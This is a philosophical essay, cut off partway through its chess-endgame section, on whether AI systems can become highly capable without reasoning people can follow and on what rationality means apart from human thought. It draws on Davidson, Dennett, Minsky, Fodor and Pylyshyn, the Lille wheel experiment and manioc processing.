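# Capability, Human-Intelligible Reasoning and Rationality Beyond the Human Case

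## What the two questions ask

A mind or machine is intelligible when people can make sense of what it does, and rational when it meets some standard of good reasoning or good choice. Computers that do better than people at demanding tasks make it harder to assume that a rational creature is simply one whose reasons another person can follow. That assumption was natural during the long period when humans were the only full example of either intelligibility or rationality.

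The first question is whether a system can become very capable while its reasoning passes beyond what people can follow. The second is what "rational" could mean if the way humans think does not define it. Answering one does not answer the other. Imagine a program that prices insurance so consistently that no customer could exploit its prices, using millions of internal numbers that nobody can interpret. The program is rational by one standard definition, but people cannot follow its reasoning. A gambler at a roulette table might explain that black is due because red has come up five times in a row. His reasoning is easy to follow, but it is mistaken because past spins do not affect the next one.

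Most of the machines in dispute are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using adjustable values called weights (large networks have billions), puts the results through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this layer after layer until it reaches an output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's output with the desired one and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a network trained in this way to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by adding a predicted piece and then predicting again from the longer text. Many models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before the final answer, and every extra piece gives the network another round of computation. Developers also train models by reward. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker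 scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the checker can be a program that tests only whether the answer is right. Because the weights are learned rather than written by hand, the philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning from the algorithm that the system ends up with. Engineers know the learning algorithm thoroughly because they wrote it, but they may not understand the algorithm it produced.

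### Four senses of "intelligible"

Capability is how reliably a system achieves results across a range of tasks, regardless of how it works internally. Intelligibility is harder to define, because people use the word for at least four different things.

A system has interpretive intelligibility if we can explain and predict what it does by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, as we do with a colleague or a dog waiting at a door. An intelligible justification is an argument for the result that a trained person can follow and check. It may have nothing to do with how anyone reached the result. An intelligible trace consists of intermediate steps that the system writes down, that people can read, and that mean what they seem to mean. An intelligible mechanism is an internal process that people understand well enough to say how it produced the result. Capability decouples from intelligibility in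 one of these senses when capability rises and that kind of intelligibility does not. This can happen in one sense but not another. For example, a machine whose internal process nobody understands may still produce proofs that any mathematician can check.

The sum 36 + 59 shows how much the senses differ. A person, a pocket calculator and a giant lookup table each return 95.

The person is easy to interpret. She wants the right answer and knows what a plus sign means, so we can predict that she will say 95 and will probably take longer than she would on 23 + 42, which needs no carrying. She can justify the answer: six and nine make fifteen, put down five and carry one, then three and five and one make nine. If she used paper, she left a trace, including a small 1 above the tens column. Traces can mislead, because a pupil who copied 95 from her neighbour and pencilled in the carry afterwards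 has left readable steps that played no part in her answer. The mechanism behind the person's answer is largely unknown. Psychologists have long disagreed over whether adults recall even sums like 3 + 2 from memory or count very quickly, and settling that would still not explain what the neurons do.

In the calculator's case, people know the mechanism best. A typical calculator stores each decimal digit as four binary digits. Six is 0110 and nine is 1001, which add to 1111, or fifteen. Because fifteen is more than nine, the circuit adds another six, which leaves 0101, or five, and carries one to the tens. There, three, five and the carry add to 1001, or nine. The display shows none of this, so there is no trace to read. We could predict the answer correctly by saying that the calculator "wants" to give the right sum, but we would learn nothing that isn't in the manual. The justification is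 again the schoolbook one, which supports 95 no matter what produced it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* provides an example of the table. It is set in a world where calculators store arithmetical facts that experts have typed in by hand, for numbers from zero to one hundred, which makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. The mechanism is easy to understand. To add 36 and 59, the machine goes to row 36, column 59, and reads off the number, with no intermediate steps to write down. The schoolbook argument still justifies the answer 95, but nothing in the device supplies that argument, and if someone had typed 96 in that cell, the other 10,200 entries would be unaffected. We can interpret the table as an adder up to 100 + 100, but not at 101 + 1, because there is no entry for it.

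So the device with the simplest mechanism has the weakest claim to be adding at all. (A language model that answers 95 may do it by a fourth route, with one part of the network estimating the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit.)

### What a right answer is evidence of

The table gets its sums right but still seems to be missing something. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, explain what is missing using an old distinction from linguistics between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Textbooks usually define competence as inner knowledge, but Millière and Rathkopf leave out the word "knowledge" to avoid the objection that the distinction applies only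 to humans. By their definition, the table performs perfectly within its range but is not competent at addition, because it has nothing to apply to a new case. A network that had learned a general method of adding would be competent, however strange the method.

Enlarging the table soon becomes impossible. A table of the sums of every pair of ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ entries. A table for every list of twenty such numbers needs 10²⁰⁰, and the observable universe holds something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Hector Levesque used a case about as simple as this in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009) to challenge John Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and Searle concludes that correct behaviour does not prove understanding. Levesque argues that even in a room where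 the required behaviour is much simpler, nothing could produce it without the appropriate mental qualities. The sizes of the tables support only the weaker conclusion that a system that copes with a vast range of cases must contain some compact procedure instead of a list. This leaves open whether people could understand that procedure.

The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it processes information, though not everyone agrees. He holds that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, and yet one could be intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. But he does not think a system lacks intelligence merely because it works differently from us. Suppose we met Martians, traded with them, read their articles in our journals and watched their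 films, and then found that their psychological mechanisms were quite unlike ours, as if a designer had chosen a different option at every point. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they were not intelligent after all.

Performance can also make a system look worse than it is. Millière and Rathkopf describe how Hu and Frank tested language models' sensitivity to grammar. They asked the models which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and separately measured which one the models gave the higher probability. The probabilities often showed a grasp of grammar that the models' direct answers did not, presumably because judging a sentence is a separate skill from tracking its grammar. But any failure can be excused this way, by saying that conditions were not ideal. In another case they discuss, models did well at analogies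 between strings of letters, then did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general competence at analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly, so the test had measured counting. Settling a dispute like this requires finding out what went wrong inside the models, as well as observing their behaviour.

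Anthropomorphism is ascribing human traits to something without sufficient evidence. The opposite error, anthropocentrism, is using human traits as the standard without justifying that choice. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that many researchers have fallen into anthropocentrism while guarding against anthropomorphism. One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Humans had outperformed language models on these, but the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had no such preparation. When Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples first, they did as well as people or better.

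### Now, with effort, or never

"People cannot follow it" may mean that they cannot follow it yet, that following it would take a great deal of work, or that no human being ever could. The philosopher Paul Humphreys made a distinction of this kind for computer simulations. According to San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, Humphreys calls a process opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know everything about it that affects what she can learn from it. He calls it essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know all of that. Study can remove ordinary opacity. San Pedro argues that it can also reduce essential opacity, but only to a minimum set by the person's own capacities.

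Humphreys put most computer simulations in the essential class because their calculations are too fast and too complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce. Creel objects that speed is irrelevant, since even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet anyone can examine it afterwards. That seems right, but it leaves at least two obstacles that are easy to confuse. A calculation may have more steps than a lifetime has seconds, even if every step is trivial, or it may be short but depend on ideas that no human can grasp. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity does not arise from the observer's limits at all.

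Two cases from physics show how hard it is to tell "with effort" from "never". Mario Krenn's research group writes programs that search for new designs of experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, recall that in 2017 one such search found a new way of entangling photons (linking particles of light so that measurements on them are correlated). Working out the physics behind such a discovery usually took weeks. Later, Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, instruments that hundreds of researchers had been refining for decades, and got more than a dozen designs that are better, at least in theory. The team could check the designs by calculation, but after half a year of analysis it still lacked an overall understanding of why they worked.

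In terms of the four senses, people can check the detector designs but have no explanation of them that they can grasp. Half a year is not long, however, and the group's own history gives a reason for patience. In 2021 it introduced an algorithm called Theseus, which represents quantum-optics experiments as graphs and prunes them down to essentials. With this better notation, its members could usually understand the solutions at once, where before they had needed weeks of study. Failing to understand something, even for a long time, does not prove that understanding it is impossible. The claim that people will never understand it needs an argument about human limits.

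### Earlier changes in what counted as intelligible

The standard of intelligibility has changed before. In the seventeenth century, understanding a natural process meant describing it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Then Newton published a law under which all bodies attract each other across empty space, with nothing pushing on them. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Mere Orthodoxy, a magazine of religion and culture, reports Noam Chomsky's view that Galileo had made mechanism the test of understanding and that Newton's discovery undermined that test. Physicists kept the law. They could follow the argument for it and use it to predict the motions of the planets, and in time most stopped demanding a mechanism.

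There have been other such occasions. A post at the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points to "sympathy", which was for a very long time the name of a mechanism, in the cosmos or in the mind, whose start and end people could see but whose workings they could not. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours suffice for any map, and it went through more cases than anyone could have worked by hand. Human thought itself has never met the strict standard. Scientists do not know where their hunches come from, and skilled people routinely do things they cannot explain.

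This history is evidence against the idea that reasoning must be intelligible by today's standards to be good. It is much less reassuring about machines, because Newton's law fits on one line and a student can learn to use it in an afternoon, while the procedure inside a large network has no known statement of that length and people did not compose it. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) offers a partial reply, arguing that a model's complexity or opacity does not limit how much understanding it can give. If that is right, scientists might come to understand a disease through a network, though they would still not understand the network itself.

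### What "rational" might mean

The second question, by contrast, has too many answers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of a rational agent. A rational decision might be the one closest to what a human would decide, the one with the best outcome, or a good enough one reached quickly. They borrow a scheme from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook that sorts the aims of AI by whether they concern reasoning or behaviour, and by whether the target is human or rational. Because the scheme separates "human" from "rational", it does not define rationality by how humans think.

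Proposals for what defines rationality fall roughly into three families. In the first, rationality is coherence, so a rational agent's preferences and probabilities are consistent with each other in the way the axioms of decision theory require. In the second, rationality is fit, so a rational agent's way of deciding does well given its environment and its limited time, memory and computing power. In the third, rationality is responding to reasons, so a rational agent believes and does what the considerations in front of it actually support.

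None of the three mentions whether a human could follow the agent's thinking, so the two questions can have separate answers. But they are connected when an observer infers beliefs and goals from a system's behavior, because the observer has to assume that the system acts more or less sensibly in light of them. A man's walk to the fridge is evidence that he wants milk only if he generally acts to get what he wants. Interpretive intelligibility therefore presupposes some notion of rationality. Tracing a circuit or checking a proof does not, because neither requires assuming that the device has goals.

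## The case that any capable mind must be largely intelligible to us

If an observer can attribute beliefs only to something that acts fairly sensibly, then a mind that made no sense to us may be impossible. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued for something close to this. Other writers have reached similar conclusions from logic, the limits that every problem-solver faces, the structure of thought, or the human records that machines learn from. These arguments are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others.

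### Finding a stranger mostly right

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacks the idea that some people or creatures might organise the world by concepts so unlike ours that no translation between us is possible. He starts from a problem every listener faces, which is telling a mistaken belief from an unfamiliar use of a word. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) He may have mistaken the boat, but if his eyesight is good and his view is clear, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You therefore reinterpret his word so that his belief is sensible.

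When we don't know a stranger's language at all, we can observe which sentences he accepts as true and when, but we cannot work out what he means without knowing what he believes, or the other way round. Davidson's solution, known as the principle of charity, is to assume that the stranger is right about most things. If he accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, we take the sentence to mean that it is raining. We may later find that he is wrong about some things, but only by assuming that he is right about most others. Davidson held that without this assumption we could not understand anyone, or even identify their mistakes.

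Davidson considers a counterexample. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but the differences would add up until nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian.

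Davidson also argues from truth that a scheme of concepts quite different from ours would have to be largely true but impossible to translate. We understand truth, he says, through sentences like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". For a foreign sentence, we have to fill in the second half with a translation, so we cannot understand what it would mean for a whole language to be true and untranslatable. He does not conclude that all speakers share one scheme, because he thinks that if we cannot make sense of schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either.

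Davidson was writing about creatures that speak, but *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) covers anything whose behaviour we might want to predict. We can predict a thing from its physical makeup, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time set. We can also take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act to get what it wants. We start by assuming perfect rationality and relax the assumption where we must. Most of the beliefs we ascribe this way are true. Even a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that the stool is close by.

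For Dennett, a believer is just a system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but the lectern isn't a believer, because this predicts only that it won't move, which we already knew. With a chess opponent, the strategy narrows many legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, so the opponent counts as a believer. If Dennett is right, a system whose behaviour makes no sense in terms of beliefs and goals is by definition not a believer.

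A critic can accept all this as an account of how we detect minds and still deny that it shows which minds could exist. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) examines Thomas Nagel's 1986 version of this objection. People whose mental age stays at nine cannot grasp many truths that other adults can. There might be beings whose understanding exceeds ours in the same way, and we could not grasp some of what they know, however we tried to interpret them.

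Edward thinks that Nagel never deals with Davidson's argument about truth, and he offers a reply on Davidson's behalf. In his example, a child who knows the rules of chess asks why a player has resigned. The players tell her that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves and show her how on the board. She cannot follow the explanation and never will, although she has every concept in it. So a person may be unable to understand a truth that her language can express. Davidson can therefore accept that there could be superior beings whose every sentence translates into English but whose reasoning no English speaker could understand.

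This reply defends Davidson by narrowing what he has proved. People who worry about very capable machines mostly fear being in the child's position, and the principle of charity does not rule that out.

Dennett answers the critic that the patterns he describes exist whether or not anyone sees them. Robert Nozick had asked him to imagine Martians so clever that they could predict the stock market by tracking particles, without thinking of brokers as believing anything. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss an objective pattern. A broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and vibrations of the voice, and the effect on the market would be the same. By the same reasoning, a machine could have beliefs that we had failed to notice, and we would still have the concepts to describe them.

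Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, doubt that interpretation would always get even that far. They ask whether an AI system could have "alien content", content that no human thought or sentence has. Suppose that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Analysts feed medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records into a data-mining system, which picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of a single factor. We may have no word for that factor and no category close to it. Cappelen and Dever add that Davidson's method requires beliefs, desires or rational actions, and such a system may have nothing like a desire.

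Their point about desires is weaker against a system that plans and acts, because an interpreter then has choices to explain. Davidson would probably call the missing category a local failure. We can tell that the system is sorting things only because we can describe those things as patients, birds and weather.

Cappelen and Dever are not pessimists themselves, and they propose two remedies. The first, bridging, is to find some content of ours that does a similar job. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, but someone who always took one for the other would still understand most of what people said. The second, integration, is to adopt the machine's category as our own. We could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes", but that would teach us no more than pointing at the light. For "gloobish" to mean the feature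 itself, we would have to defer to the machine as people defer to experts about words they only half understand. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether anyone can defer like that to something that may not know anything.

### Could anyone think illogically?

Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician whose work began modern logic, thought the laws of logic bind anything that makes judgements. Some of his contemporaries held that these laws describe how human minds happen to work. In the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege asks what they would say about beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours. They would have to say that one set of laws holds for us and another for those beings, whereas Frege would call it a new kind of madness. If he was right, a capable mind anywhere reasons well or badly by the same standard as we do.

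Ludwig Wittgenstein complained that Frege never said what this madness would be like. In his notes on the foundations of mathematics, he imagines people who pile timber to various heights and sell it at a price proportional to the area of ground it covers. We try to show them their mistake by spreading out a small pile. They agree that it is now a lot of wood and costs more. Wittgenstein suggests we would conclude that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a different system of payment.

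It is hard to say exactly what is illogical about the wood sellers' practice. If "a lot of wood" means wood that covers a lot of ground, what they say is true and their trade is merely odd. If they mean quantity, as we do, it is hard to say what they believe. Do they expect a pile to burn for longer once it is spread out? Why does nobody buy tall piles, spread them out and sell them at a profit? Barry Stroud argued in the 1960s that such examples seem intelligible only because Wittgenstein leaves out the wider consequences.

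James Conant traces the problem back to theology in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991), starting with the question of whether an all-powerful God can make a contradiction true. Aquinas answered that nobody could do such a thing, because it isn't a possible act, so God's power is no less for being unable to do it. Descartes thought this still set a limit on God. He held that God could have made contradictions true, although he gave us minds that cannot understand how. Descartes said we can touch the possibility in thought, as we can touch a mountain without getting our arms around it. This leads to what Conant calls the Cartesian Predicament, in which Descartes has to grasp the possibility well enough to be thinking about anything, though by his own account nobody can think it.

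Conant finds a solution to the problem of logically alien thought in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*. In *Elucidation and Nonsense in Frege and Early Wittgenstein*, he draws attention to a remark in which Wittgenstein corrects Frege. Frege's wording implies that some propositions are not legitimately constructed, but Wittgenstein holds that all of them are. If a string of words makes no sense, that is only because nobody has given a meaning to some of its parts. On this reading, nobody has yet given the phrase "logically alien thought" a sense, so it doesn't name something beyond the limits of thought.

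Defenders of readings like Conant's, on which talk of illogical thought is gibberish, must explain how anyone can reason through such talk and learn from it. They appeal to the psychology of the philosopher who is under the illusion of making sense. McManus (2014) argues that this doesn't help, because a lack of sense cannot explain why a confusion seems intelligible to the person who has it.

A more direct objection draws on an example of Hilary Putnam's, which Conant discusses. It once seemed inconceivable that someone could travel in a straight line, always in the same direction, and arrive back where she started, until physicists began to take seriously a geometry of space in which she could. If people have been wrong about what is conceivable before, their present failure to conceive of another logic is weak evidence that there is none. But the physicists gave "straight line" a use that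 other people could learn; they did not come to think a contradiction. Anyone who wants to describe an alien logic would have to make it learnable in the same way, and it would then no longer be alien.

That reply establishes less than it seems to, because a chain of a trillion inferences can be valid and still be too long for anyone to follow.

### The same limits, the same inventions

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that aliens would resemble us for practical reasons. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he predicts that we could converse with them if they were willing, though he calls his arguments "very weak". He defines intelligence as the ability to quickly solve hard problems, such as how to build a spaceship.

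His principle of economics starts from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He argues that it must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage them. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of features. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would never meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. If it groups features into objects, it can learn from those because they recur.

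His principle of sparseness is that when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical. There are very few small sets of rules, and each has a vast number of consequences, so two such sets rarely have consequences that differ only slightly. Minds that search among simple ideas should therefore find the same ones.

Minsky tested this with his student Daniel Bobrow by running Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. They ran a few thousand, starting with the smallest tables. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky concluded that a machine with a similar but different way of counting would have to be far more complicated,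 so a mind would be unlikely to find it first.

Arithmetic is just as rigid when someone tries to alter it deliberately. If they leave out the number 4, then 2 + 2 needs another answer. If that answer is 5, then 5, 7 and 9 become even, and making the rest consistent produces ordinary arithmetic with the numbers renamed. If they instead treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3, so the system no longer works for counting objects.

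A few thousand tiny machines are a small sample, and adding a symbol to a string is easy on a tape. Something else might have been easy on another kind of computer. Minsky only suspects that objects, causes and goals are as isolated as arithmetic. Stephen Wolfram would also question the link between sophistication and likeness to us. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he argues that swirling patterns on a planet can be computationally as sophisticated as anything on Earth, and he is willing to call them alien intelligence. Minsky's answer to such suggestions was that storms and streams don't seem to solve the problems for which we think intelligence is needed, so there is little point in calling them intelligent.

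The more damaging limit is one that Minsky admits. His argument may apply only to the early stages of mental evolution, and beings far beyond us might have concerns that we could not understand. Nor do neural networks search upwards from the smallest rule tables. Training adjusts billions of weights at once, so a network need not find the simple ideas first. (Whether separately trained networks end up with similar internal codes is something researchers can measure.)

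### Whoever can think "John loves Mary"

Minsky also thought that any general intelligence must be able to treat a whole thought as one part of another, as a sentence can contain a clause. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a more exact argument about the parts of thoughts in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book may know how to ask for the station and nothing else, but a speaker of the language who can say "John loves Mary" can also say "Mary loves John".

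Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by proposing that thoughts have parts. If a mind has symbols for John, Mary and loving, and a rule for combining them, it can think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. If each thought were a single unstructured symbol, we would have no reason to expect a mind capable of one to be capable of the other. They concluded that minds need structured representations, much like sentences in logic, and that a neural network would have to implement such a system to explain what minds do.

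Paul Smolensky replied that a network can have the structure without containing the symbols in any obvious form. For example, John could be the pair of numbers (0.28, 0.96) and Mary (0.96, −0.28), while the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). To represent "John loves Mary", we multiply each number for John by each number for lover, do the same for Mary and beloved, and add the two resulting grids. The sum has rows (0.936, −0.352) and (0.352, 0.936). Swapping the roles gives "Mary loves John", with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). John's numbers appear in neither grid, but we can recover them from the first by multiplying each row by the lover pair, entry by entry, and adding up each row, which gives 0.28 and 0.96.

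Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that parts that are not actually present cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain why thought is systematic. They also argued that a network could use Smolensky's code without having to be systematic, whereas they wanted an explanation of why minds always are. Their objection leaves open whether a capable machine must be built the way they thought minds are. Researchers have since found symbol-like mechanisms in some networks, but Smolensky's grids show that a system may combine ideas in an orderly way while its numbers look like noise to anyone who doesn't know the code.

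### A diet of human records

Andy Clark (2015), in *You Are What You Eat*, accepts that engineers will not know in detail what a learning machine has encoded, but denies that this makes the machine alien. To become generally intelligent, a machine will need a great store of facts about the world, and the largest one available is the words and pictures that people leave online. A machine that looks for the features that best capture those records may have little choice but to arrive at concepts like ours. It need not have a body, because the records also contain traces of human bodily feelings. Clark calls the idea tentative and a little playful.

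He was right that machines would learn from people, at least for language models. But learning from people does not guarantee that a machine means what they mean. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever point out that a system may produce the English sentence "Lucie is high risk" without its output meaning that. They imagine a bank whose network, SmartCredit, has learned from millions of credit scores that human assessors gave. It gives Lucie 550 and the bank turns her down. She points to a number in the middle of the network, 13,483, and asks what it means about her. The bank tells her that it means nothing by itself. Although SmartCredit has learned entirely from human judgements, nobody at the bank can tell her why she got 550.

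Clark could reply that he predicted this opacity, and that features which predict human records well are likely to be ones the people who made the records had in mind. This seems plausible for everyday concepts. It seems less plausible for what a model learns when a program rewards it based only on its answers, since no human record shows it how to reach them.

### Which kind of intelligibility

If Davidson and Dennett are right, any mind has interpretive intelligibility, meaning that we could ascribe beliefs and goals to it and expect most of the beliefs to be true. We might still be unable to follow its cleverest reasoning. Frege's argument concerns justification, and if it is right, a good argument is good by our standards too, but it may be too long for a person to check.

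Minsky's principles would support both interpretive and mechanistic intelligibility for simple matters such as counting and trade, but less so as minds grew more advanced. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about mechanism, and would guarantee that the mechanism has meaningful parts, though people would still have to find them. Clark argues that a capable mind's concepts would be familiar, which would make it interpretively intelligible, but concedes that its mechanism may stay opaque.

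None of these arguments shows that a machine's written reasoning must let us understand how it reached its answer. A machine could have human concepts, obey the laws of logic and build its thoughts from orderly parts, and still write down steps it never used, like the pupil who copied the answer 95 and then pencilled in the carry.

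## The case that capability can do without intelligible reasoning

The pupil who copied the answer 95 relied on a neighbour who had done the sum, but the opposing case starts from successes that nobody worked out. If effective designs and methods can arise without reasoning, then a machine might become very capable without any reasoning that people could follow.

### Reasons that nobody had

A common cuckoo hatches blind and naked in the nest of another species. Within a day or two it works an egg onto its back and heaves it over the rim, and it repeats this until it is alone in the nest. The reason for this behaviour is that the foster parents can bring only so much food, and the chick now gets all of it. Dennett points out in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) that the chick doesn't need to know this reason.

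Natural selection could have produced chicks that push eggs out of the nest without anything reasoning about food. If some ancestral chicks squirmed in a way that occasionally tipped an egg out, they would have eaten better than chicks that lay still. More of them would have survived to breed, and their young would have inherited the squirm. Any change that made the squirm work more often would have spread for the same reason.

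Dennett calls this competence without comprehension, and he calls a reason that no one has thought of a "free-floating rationale". He compares the food sieve that a caddis fly larva builds with a lobster trap. The two share many features for similar reasons, but the reasons for the trap's design appear in a patent application, while the reasons for the sieve's design aren't represented in the larva's brain or anywhere else. He thinks Alan Turing discovered the same thing about arithmetic. Computers used to be people, many of them with degrees in mathematics, and Turing showed that a machine could do their work without knowing what arithmetic is.

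Dennett thinks comprehension is built up gradually from parts that comprehend nothing, and that the more a system can do, the less convincing it is to insist that it understands nothing. He does not conclude that comprehension is useless. The cuckoo example also only partly supports the argument, because a biologist can state the chick's reason in one sentence.

Selection can also produce designs that are hard to explain. In the 1990s the engineer Adrian Thompson had a computer evolve a circuit on a reconfigurable chip by repeatedly keeping and varying the designs that best distinguished a low tone from a high one. The final circuit worked, but it needed some components that had no wired connection to the output. Thompson and a colleague were able to explain much of how it worked only after extensive laboratory investigation.

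### Improving a wheel

People think about the technology they make, and Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested how much that thinking matters in an experiment in Lille, published in 2019. They built a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. Students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries at making the wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long, and the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds before starting. Each student's pay depended partly on how well the next one did.

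Two things determine the wheel's speed. It is easier to spin when the weights are near the hub, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass begins above the hub and towards the downhill side. These conflict, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin. After the five tries, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or answered "no difference".

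The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the chains closed about seven-tenths of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum. Students' understanding did not improve. First-generation students got an average of 4.6 of the ten predictions right and fifth-generation students 4.5, when guessing would give 3.3. "They had no clue about why it works," Derex says in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*.

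In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of the wheel, but this made no clear difference to the wheel's speed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about keeping the weights close to the hub, 17 got one about the centre of mass, and only six got one that covered both. The other 18 got irrelevant theories. Students whose theory covered only one of the two factors mostly built wheels to match it. They then did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other.

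François Osiurak's group in Lyon noticed that "no difference", one of the test's three answers, was never correct. A student who assumed that all three came up equally often would choose it about a third of the time and be wrong each time they did. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that when the group repeated the experiment without that option, understanding rose along with speed. Understanding rose again in the group's later experiment, described in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*.

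Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, raised a deeper objection, that the students had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. With 90 participants in Gothenburg, they found no link between test scores and wheel speed. They also graded the written theories from 0 to 4, and found that the theories improved over the first four generations and that better theories were associated with faster wheels.

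So the most striking part of the Lille result, that understanding stayed flat while performance climbed, has not held up well. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd make the weaker claim that a technology can improve without its users understanding it better. They deny having said that reasoning plays no role. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin told Scientific American that the students clearly weren't moving weights at random. They mostly kept the centre of mass at the hub or in the part of the wheel where it would help.

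It is hard to say whether such a hunch counts as understanding. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, calls "causal understanding" a slippery term and complains that researchers who credit progress to copying have avoided asking what goes on in the copier's mind. Either way, someone who cannot put the hunch into words has a capability without a reason that anyone else can follow.

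### A recipe that knows more than the cook

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example with higher stakes. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root whose bitter varieties can poison people with cyanide. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, describes how people in the Amazon scrape, grate, soak and boil the roots and leave them to stand for two days. The root stores its cyanide in a compound called linamarin, which an enzyme in the plant can break down. Grating tears the cells open so the enzyme reaches the linamarin, and the cyanide can then escape as gas or wash away.

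A cook who went straight to boiling would probably destroy the enzyme before it could break down the cyanogenic glycosides. According to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, boiling whole fresh cassava roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide. Scientists still have not fully explained the recipe. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, which models it, found no direct data on grating and had to infer its benefit from studies of broken cells.

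In a passage included in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Henrich imagines a mother who experiments to see which steps of a traditional food preparation she really needs. She finds a shorter method that removes the bitter taste and gives her more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family develops the symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning. Henrich calls the traditional steps "causally opaque" because someone learning them cannot easily infer what each one does or how it depends on the others.

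In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin separate two claims in Henrich's account. The first is that traditions often surpass any individual's ingenuity. The second, which they find much less intuitive, is that people are disposed to copy opaque traditions blindly. The case for capability without intelligible reasoning needs only the first claim, because a tradition can be better than people's reasons for following it, whatever those reasons are.

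### Perfect play without a plan

Chemists eventually found most of the reasons for the manioc recipe, but in some chess endings there may be no reason of the kind people want. An endgame tablebase lists every position with a small number of pieces and records who wins with best play and how fast. For king and queen against king, a program starts with every way of placing the three pieces on the board with either side to move, at most 64 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 524,288 positions. It removes the illegal ones and then works backwards.

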